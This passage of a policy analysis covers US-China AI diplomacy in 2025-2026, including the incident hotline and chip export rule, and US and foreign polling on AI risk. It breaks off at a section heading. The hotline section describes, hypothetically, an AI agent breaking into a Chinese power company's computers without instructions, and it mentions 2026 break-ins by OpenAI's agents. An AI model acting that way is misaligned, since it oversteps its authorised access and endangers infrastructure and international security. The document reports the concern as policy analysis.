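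Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States then refused to sign the declaration. Britain also refused, but its officials complained that the text was too vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. Britain's refusal should therefore not be counted as a victory for the race narrative.

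In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December an international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. Yaqi Li, in the China Focus prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), treats the new names as a sign that Washington had stopped seeing AI as a shared danger. But names are weak evidence of what an institute's staff do, and the network's new name still mentions measuring and evaluating advanced AI, which is much of what a safety institute does.

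At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supported multilateral oversight. Li calls this a reversal of the two countries' roles two years earlier. That seems right about the United States but not about China, which had published its own plan for global AI governance shortly before the Bletchley summit.

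A month before Kratsios spoke, the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both restricted to non-military AI. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Governments can exchange views at the dialogue, but it has no power to make rules. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay opposed them.

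Yet the United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration that same month, so Washington evidently had no general objection to signing a document that China had signed. Kratsios told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, but signing did not contradict him because the declaration contained no concrete commitments. The Paris text was not binding either. Washington may have refused to sign it because of its language, or because a new administration wanted to mark a break with Biden.

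### Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 but set up no joint framework on AI. In Beijing in May 2026, they created two boards to manage trade and investment. They also seem to have discussed AI, since a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said in July that China wanted to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on it. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) does not describe that consensus.

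US-China relations over AI were tense just before Xi's visit to Washington. In early September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of industrial-scale "distillation", which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. On 9 September, China's foreign ministry asked Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Five days later, Trump publicly dismissed the idea of guardrails on AI.

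On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. They met during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), but did not discuss chip controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, but they had already held AI talks in Geneva. The new talks were led by more senior officials, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng.

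Later that week Trump and Xi approved the results. The official White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced two measures, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). One was a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November. The other was a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both in similar words. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

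The channel is meant for cases when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's computers without being told to. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might prepare to retaliate. A call from Washington could stop them, but only if American officials already knew what had happened and the Chinese believed them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction for this reason.

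The governments had not settled how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call.

The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", and Xinhua reported that Xi still used "artificial intelligence" in November. This difference is a reason to be careful with American accounts of what Xi has agreed to, even though the word itself matters little.

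### Whether the dialogue met in November

Chinese negotiators ran short of time in September and planned to take up the details in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), by the Chinese state-media commentary account Yuyuan Tantian. The piece suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a serious risk or a severe loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one. Penalizing that failure would go well beyond anything the two governments had announced.

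Bessent gave a different list, expecting the two countries to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Neither list includes a limit on how capable a model may be or how much computing power a developer may use.

The Korea Times took the promised November exchange to be the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen. But on 24 November, five days after that meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still said the dialogue was due that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue begins"), from Taiwan, gave the date as the 27th. Both articles appeared before that date, so they are evidence only that the dialogue was planned. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri, the critic of deregulation, proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release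 a system.

### Shenzhen

Bessent wanted the United States and China to have no illusions about their differences over AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. On 19 November, Trump and Xi talked for about an hour. In Xinhua's account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi asked for better coordination against AI's safety risks, but the account includes no AI agreement. 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report that closely follows the Chinese version, adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and AI. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries.

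Trump took two positions on AI regulation that day. Interfax-Ukraine reported that in his speech to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit he opposed "globalist" regulation and anything else that might restrain AI, although he admitted that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful handling. But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to rules from an international body and is willing to make some with Xi, but they are harder to reconcile if he literally opposes anything that might restrain AI.

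He announced the "joint guardrails" the next day, explaining that the technology "may be too super". KJZZ did not report what they would contain, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which does not describe any either. BigGo Finance is also a doubtful source, because it reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain their trade truce, while Reuters reported that the truce's fate was still open. This evidence shows only an intention to agree on guardrails.

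Bessent was more specific about military AI. He told CNBC that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but might be allowed under the second, depending on what "major" means. "Involved" is vague too. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by software is involved in the decision but may not really be making it.

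Xinhua's account does not confirm any of this. Xi's general call for human control is consistent with Bessent's version, but the account does not mention military decisions. Bessent may have described a real conversation that Beijing preferred not to publish, or made a general remark by Xi sound more precise than it was. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding therefore has a weaker basis than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons but appeared in both governments' summaries.

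Trump and Xi could put an agreement in writing that week when they wanted to. On the day they met, they and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration, reported by Global Times, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The newspaper called three-way negotiations unfair and unrealistic for now because China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, so even this declaration may lead to little.

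### The chip rule

American controls already restricted shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the November rule extended them to chips that those companies rent abroad. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, is dated Sunday 15 November. The bureau filed the rule the next day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

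Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation chips can do. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score roughly 16,000 points each. Training the most advanced American models takes many thousands of such chips, so a Chinese company could still rent enough for modest projects but not enough to train a rival model.

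The rule can also apply to chips already in place. If a data center in another country starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese customer, its owner needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, because American officials think chips sent there are more likely to reach unauthorized users. The rivalry therefore also burdens countries other than the United States and China, including four members of APEC, whose leaders met that week.

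The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may be open to legal challenge. The US export control bureau used to advise companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it had asked Congress for a law extending its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The press release unusually says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. It also means that the department run by Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, helped write the restriction. Hawks in one department undermining doves in another therefore cannot fully explain the week's contradictions. Bessent said that agreeing to keep humans involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

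Domestic politics may explain the timing. Huang had just resigned from Nvidia after admitting to a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, who was under investigation for possible chip smuggling. Morrison Foerster notes that observers expected close scrutiny from Congress. Putnam's account of bargaining at two tables suggests that a president about to announce cooperation with Xi also had reason to look tough first. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but Xi still received Trump three days later.

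### Why crisis measures and not limits

Governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents and, if Bessent is right, to keep humans involved in major military operations. No two governments have agreed to stop or slow the development of more capable AI. This record does not show which of several possible reasons for that matters most.

This chronology covers only one sequence of events and, for the bilateral agreements, one pair of countries. Trump took office and DeepSeek released R1 in the same month, January 2025, so what followed cannot be attributed to either. Nor can the chronology prove whether negotiators would have reached a stronger agreement without talk of rivalry. It can still be evidence against an explanation that predicts something that did not happen.

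Countries whose leaders describe AI as a race can still cooperate. In 2026, Trump announced joint guardrails and repeated that "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference. The evidence better supports a weaker criticism of the race narrative, that it rules out anything that might slow one's own side. Yet Biden's officials, who talked more about safety in public and less about winning, agreed to no limits with China either. The race narrative may have made limits less likely under Trump, but they were already unlikely.

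The two countries' interests explain more of why they would accept a hotline but not a limit on AI development. Neither gains from a war that starts because a runaway program looks like an attack, so both can want a hotline while still competing as hard. A limit on development would affect them unequally. Freezing both countries' best models today would preserve the United States' lead, which China has reason to reject, and Washington would reject a limit that let China catch up. But these interests were much the same in Busan in 2025, when the leaders set up no AI channel, so they cannot explain why one appeared a year later. The accidents of 2026, including the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, are one possible reason.

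A limit on training is also much harder to verify than a hotline. Each government can tell whether a hotline works by using it. To check a limit, China would have to know what is happening inside American data centers, and the United States would have to know what is happening inside Chinese ones. Yet governments do make promises that nobody can check. An outsider could hardly tell whether a human or a machine had approved an air strike, and Bessent still presented the agreement on military AI as a major achievement. It seems that governments refuse an agreement because it is hard to verify mainly when they would lose a lot if the other side cheated.

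The chip rule suggests that some checking is possible. It requires exporters to identify a data center's customers and their owners, and it counts the computing power those customers can use. Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI development would need similar information. But it is easier to demand records from a company that wants American chips than from a rival government, and the rule does not cover Chinese data centers that run on Chinese chips.

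Trade bargaining explains where the AI talks took place. The trade negotiators led them, and UDN reported that preparations for the November round were part of the same process. In September China planned to import at least 10 million tons of American coal in each of the next two years, and the two sides discussed better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. An AI dialogue is easy to add to such a package. But the Busan truce did not include one, so a trade deal does not automatically bring AI cooperation. Washington also probably would not have issued the chip rule that week if it had been softening its technology policy to get a trade deal. It may have wanted the rule to bargain with, although no public evidence shows this.

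Trump prefers to attribute such outcomes to friendship. He told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times. Xi met him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Personal ties may help explain why so much of the Shenzhen outcome was oral. They also make it fragile, because a successor can take over a written agreement more easily than a friendship. But Biden reached the nuclear statement with Xi without any such show of affection.

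Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve discussions on AI. His view fits race models in which a large lead lets a country be careful. If he is right, a strong new Chinese model could end the talks, even if the risks under discussion had grown. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

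Unequal burdens and the difficulty of checking compliance are the most convincing reasons for the lack of limits, because both applied under Biden and Trump. The race narrative better explains the form that cooperation took after January 2025, when Trump's officials attacked rules from international bodies but negotiated directly with the rival. Public opposition to international rules may also be an obstacle, which survey experiments can test more directly than diplomatic history can.

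### The researchers who kept meeting

American and Chinese researchers kept holding unofficial talks, known as "Track II" diplomacy, while their governments were not discussing AI. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began theirs on AI and security in October 2019 and have held twelve rounds, according to Li's essay. The talks continued through the pandemic, a trade war, a crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. Private foundations paid for them, so neither government could end them by cutting a budget.

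Their main product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. They published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Two negotiators can approve the same sentence and understand it differently, and officials who want to define an "incident" will face this kind of problem.

Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists from both countries. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants named five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. These are closer to limits on development than anything the two governments have agreed to. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, an American organization, met Chinese scholars at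 Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how their countries regulate the most capable models.

Li argues that these contacts survived because researchers in both countries face the same technical risks, know each other well and lack an established international body to do the work for them. Cooperation on climate change, by contrast, depended on presidents' support and shrank when Trump withdrew it in his first term. Li also claims that research cooperation "intensified" under the second Trump administration, but the evidence for this is weaker because the essay lists channels that survived without counting those that closed. Li wrote that there might be no official framework for AI cooperation during Trump's presidency, but this soon proved too pessimistic, given the September agreement.

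It is unclear whether the researchers helped bring about that agreement. By Li's own account, American participants in these talks have little contact with the people who advise Congress, and there is no procedure for adopting the glossary's definitions in American standards. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes foreigners wonder whether they speak for themselves. Yuyuan Tantian's writer consulted leading Track II participants before listing what the November dialogue might cover, so some of their ideas are at least reaching state media.

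Researchers from the same two countries are the closest comparison to the political leaders in these years. They heard the same speeches about winning, yet some of them agreed on red lines. But scientists give up nothing by signing such a statement, whereas a president who signs one might have to stop a company from building its next model.

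## What opinion surveys show about AI risk and the race with China

Polls offer support both to American politicians who call AI a race and to their critics. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% of Americans rated the importance of leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. RAND concluded that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a race the country must win. But Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority of voters wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result.

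Many Americans want both a lead in AI and rules to keep it safe. Gallup asked the same people about both in 2025. According to Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted the government to keep its rules on safety and data security even if they slowed AI down. Those shares add up to 159%, so at least 59% must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, just as a sports fan can want her country to win medals and still want drug tests.

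### How much depends on the question

Several of the organizations that poll Americans about AI have an interest in the results. RAND, which does much of its research for the US government, paid for its survey from its own income and from donations. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to keep the United States ahead in technology, so the 80% support for safety rules hardly suited the sponsor. Change Research, where Swartz is head of product, polls mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, and his article also advertises the firm's data.

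The AI Policy Institute, which published *AI Toplines* (2026), favors regulation. Its *New Polling* (2026) presented earlier results alongside an allied group's demand for AI legislation. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition including musicians, actors and writers, wants AI companies to respect copyright. Jones (2026) reported on its poll in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, an article for the news site Semafor.

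Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy, drew the figures in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) from a panel that it recruits by random sampling. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll. Fox News has a Democratic and a Republican firm conduct its polls together. The pollster Scott Rasmussen conducted the survey in *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) from Napolitan News Service, which sells subscriptions to its results.

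| Poll | Who answered | What they rated or chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | Importance of US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest") | 37% gave 10; 72% gave 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June 2026 | How important it is for the US to be "the world's leader" in developing AI | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
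| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | US adults, 2025 | Keeping safety rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or the fastest possible development with fewer rules | 80% to 9%; 11% unsure |
| Change Research (Swartz) | 2,702 registered voters, 3–7 April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News (Balara) | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
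| Napolitan News Service | 1,000 registered voters, 9–10 March 2026 | Which is riskier: limited regulation, or strict regulation that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader" | 43% said limited regulation, 33% strict; 23% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Keeping AI from enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", or freedom for AI developers | 71% to 17% |
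| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | More government safety review, or no new reviews and faster development | 69% to 19% |
| Human Artistry Campaign (Jones) | Americans; results published 6 March 2026 | Support for AI guardrails, for copyright, and for leading China in technology | Guardrails and copyright ahead of leading China |

RAND and Pew may have measured much the same opinion. RAND emphasized the 72% who answered 6 or more, but just under 45% answered 9 or 10, close to Pew's 43% for "extremely" or "very" important. Adding the people who answered "somewhat" brings Pew's figure to 77%, a little above RAND's 72%. Neither organization asked what people would give up for the lead.

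The AI Policy Institute's 71% may not show support for a race, because the alternative was freedom for AI developers. A voter who distrusts technology companies could choose strategic advantage without caring much about China. The institute's question on safety review mentions foreign competitors in its introduction, but the option offered to voters was only to develop AI quickly. In the institute's June 2024 poll, 75% of voters in both parties chose a "careful controlled approach" over speed, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. That approach meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a hawk could choose it too.

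The Human Artistry Campaign's ranking is weak evidence of how people would choose between copyright and American leadership in AI, because someone may support copyright more strongly and still not accept the US falling behind to protect it. The campaign has also made use of fear of China. In its earlier poll of Trump voters, 80% feared that adversaries like China were training AI on American content, according to Mediaite's *Poll*.

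The Change Research, Fox News and Napolitan polls did set caution or regulation against competition with China. Fox's question mentioned no drawback to the careful approach, so a voter might have thought that careful development would keep the country ahead. Napolitan described a danger on each side, let people say they were not sure, and found no majority. The Politico poll also found no majority, with Americans split over slowing AI at the risk of falling behind.

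Question wording therefore explains most of the contradiction, because people can think a lead over China is important without making it their top priority. When Americans must choose between rules and the lead, more seem to choose rules, but the size of that group is uncertain and many people are undecided.

Many Americans may also find the choice odd because they don't think the United States is ahead. In June 2026, 36% told Pew that China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were not sure. Trump, by contrast, has claimed that the United States leads by a year or more.

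The alternatives offered can substantially change people's answers. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the same ban to mandatory safety measures. Including a neutral option also matters. The institute found that 64% favored restricting the sharing of AI with China, Russia and other adversaries. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* reports an April 2025 poll in which only 40% approved of restricting China's access to critical technologies such as AI, while 44% chose "neutral".

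### Who worries, and about what

The harms Americans most expect from AI are to their everyday lives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how people expected AI to affect 13 areas over the next ten years. The largest share, 69%, expected harm to privacy, followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Medical research was the exception, with 57% expecting AI to help.

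In the same study, 43% expected AI to have a bad effect on "U.S. competition with China", and 5% expected a good one. It is hard to say what the 43% meant, since they might have expected China to win or the rivalry to turn dangerous. Another 30% were unsure, a higher share than for any other area.

People worry more about other people's jobs than their own. In an Annenberg survey, only 29% said they were worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, found the same gap in earlier American and British surveys.

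Loss of control is harder to rank among the public's concerns. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure it was addressed. But this statement combines a claim about danger with a demand for action, the institute gave no argument against it, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) lists misinformation, lost jobs and privacy as the leading concerns, with fewer people worried about threats to human civilization. Most Americans apparently accept that AI might escape control when a pollster raises the possibility, but they worry more about other dangers.

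Women are more worried about AI than men and less interested in winning a race. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 65% of women and 47% of men are more concerned than excited about AI. Half of men told Pew that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 36% of women.

Older people also care more about leading, with 56% of those aged 65 and over giving one of those two answers, compared with 26% of adults under 30. But polls differ on whether older people are more worried. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the same month, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found almost no difference, with 59% of the oldest group and 55% of adults under 30 more concerned. Pew's figures deserve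 more weight here because the institute used panels that people join by choice. Such panels tend to be least reliable for young adults, some of whom click through the questions to collect the reward.

In February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to use it responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

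Answers about who should handle AI safety also depend on wording. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% wanted the government to set safety standards and 24% wanted companies to do so. But when Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 43% named companies and 28% the government. The word "responsible" may have made people think of who should take the blame. When Gallup asked who should test AI and allowed more than one answer, 72% chose independent experts, the most popular answer. Most of the AI Policy Institute's questions offered no such choice.

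### The trend since 2021

Repeating the same question measures changes in opinion better than comparing answers to different questions. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Gallup has asked whether AI does more harm or good, most recently in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Napolitan News Service (2026) has asked whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. The table shows the percentage of respondents who answered each question negatively.

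| Question | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| The same, adults under 30 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| The same, adults under 30 | – | – | 30 | 27 | 36 | 47 |
| Bad for America (Napolitan) | – | – | 34 | – | 28 | 39 |

Most of the rise in Pew's figures came between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gallup and Napolitan both found that attitudes improved in 2025 and worsened in 2026, but Gallup's latest figure is no higher than its 2023 figure. Only young adults are clearly more negative than they were three years ago. Fear for jobs has grown more steadily. The share who told Pew that AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

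These series end in the summer of 2026 or earlier. In September, 64% of respondents told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but AP-NORC asked a different question from those in the series, so the result cannot show whether concern rose in the autumn.

The sharpest change in opinion in 2026 was about data centers. Annenberg interviewed nearly the same people in February and March and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be due to chance.

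### Have Democrats and Republicans moved apart?

Republicans and Democrats have not diverged in how much they worry about AI. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2025) that they were more concerned than excited about it. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a reprint of Pew's analysis. A year after Pew's survey, the AI Policy Institute found Democrats somewhat more concerned, by 61% to 52%, but it used a different question and a less reliable sample.

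Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the government to regulate AI. In 2024, with Biden in office, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in it. By February 2026, with Trump in office, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Many people seem to have been judging the president. But Democrats also lost confidence in companies. The share with little or none rose from 59% to 65%, while the Republican share fell from 60% to 53%. One possible reason is that the heads of several large AI companies had become visible allies of Trump by then.

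Democrats are also more likely to want regulation, although majorities of both parties do. In the summer of 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both figures had risen since the spring, and the gap between them had hardly changed.

Republicans and Democrats differ most over the rivalry with China. In Pew's June survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. Yet 43% of Democrats thought China was already ahead, compared with 30% of Republicans. This suggests that fear of falling behind is not enough to make people want to race. Pew's report gives no earlier figures for these questions, so it cannot show whether the gap has grown.

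Democrats and Republicans also differ on international cooperation. In May 2026, Fox News asked voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act alone, and they split 51% to 49%. About 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate, and about as many Republicans wanted to act alone (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

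Two years earlier, the idea had looked much more popular. The Fulcrum reported that 77% of Americans, including 71% of Republicans, favored an international agency that could inspect large AI projects. The figure seems to come from a University of Maryland survey, which the university announced in *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Republicans may have changed their minds after Trump's officials attacked global governance. But the wording of the questions may also explain the difference. The Maryland survey described a specific agency with a familiar model, the UN's nuclear inspectors, while Fox offered independence as the alternative, a word that appeals to many Americans. These two results aren't enough to tell how much each explanation contributed.

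People who are hostile to China do not always want a more distant relationship with it. YouGov found that 54% of Americans considered China unfriendly or an enemy, but only 15% wanted a more distant relationship, while 35% wanted a closer one. A president who negotiates with Beijing may face less public opposition than the hostility suggests.

### Other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In 2026 the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. According to GZERO Media (2026), the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Just over a third of all respondents listed AI among their top concerns for the next five years, a larger share than listed geopolitical rivalries. Many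 described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety, so this fear is not limited to Americans.

One explanation for the difference is that people in richer countries have more office jobs to lose to AI, while people in poorer ones hope it will bring economic growth. Trust in government may also matter. Stanford's AI institute notes that Southeast Asians are the most optimistic about AI and the most confident that their own governments can regulate it (Stanford HAI, 2026).

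Optimism and worry can also go together. In a 32-country survey by Ipsos (2026), people under 35 were the most likely to be both excited (56%) and nervous (52%) about AI. Ipsos reports that attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023, when concern jumped in the United States.

Survey sponsors abroad also have an interest in the results. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) says that "most" Australians think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, but its figure is 46%.

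### Opinion in China

The few surveys from China show much more enthusiasm for AI. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78% of Chinese respondents said AI had more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share in any country polled, compared with 35% of Americans. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population, so they do not represent the whole country.

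In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua, China's two most prestigious universities. About 80% thought AI would do more good than harm. Only 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. In a YouGov poll the year before, about 60% of Americans had supported a pause. But 85% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% doubted that AI would be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. The published results include no question on whether China must lead, so they can't be compared with RAND's or Pew's on that point.

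The students may have been careful about what they said. The researchers recruited them on campus forums and paid them through the messaging service WeChat, whose accounts are tied to real identities, so a student who opposed regulation by the Chinese government had some reason not to say so. But the students most often chose surveillance as the most worrying risk of AI, an unlikely answer from people who only wanted to please the authorities. The question did not specify whose surveillance, which may have made that answer safer to give.

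*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) measured how much respondents' caution can distort Chinese polls. It used a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Half of the respondents get an additional, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it. Support for the Communist Party was above 90% in direct questioning but between 50% and 70% in the list experiment. Opinions on AI are less dangerous to express than opinions on the party, so the distortion is probably smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

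Censorship would still influence the answers to an anonymous survey, because people who have read mostly good news about AI in state media may sincerely believe that it is safe. Their honest answers would be a fair measure of Chinese opinion, but not of what people in China would think without censorship.

### Where the opinions come from

People who use AI tend to view it more favorably. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may have reassured people, or those who disliked it may have avoided it.

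In RAND's survey, respondents who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership in AI as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. They were no more worried than other respondents about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that worry about Chinese AI comes from people's general view of China, which is plausible. But respondents rated their own familiarity, and enthusiasm for American technology may lead people to read more about AI.

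Republicans may care more about leadership because Trump does, or he may be echoing them. Age may also account for some of the gap between the parties, because older Americans care more about leadership and are more likely to be Republicans.

Some people may have little opinion about AI policy until a pollster asks. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people whether they wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for speed rose by 14 percentage points to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. The threat may have persuaded people, but some may also have changed their answers because they guessed why the question was repeated. The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China.

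Even the clearest change in the American surveys, a 14-point rise in concern in Pew's series between 2022 and 2023, has several possible causes. In that period, millions of people tried ChatGPT, newspapers covered it heavily, and well-known scientists and chief executives began to warn that AI could end in catastrophe.

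## Experiments on rivalry messages and party cues

Polls show that many Americans care about leading China in AI, but polls don't show whether warnings from leaders made them care. Survey experiments can better answer that question.

### Four versions of an arms race

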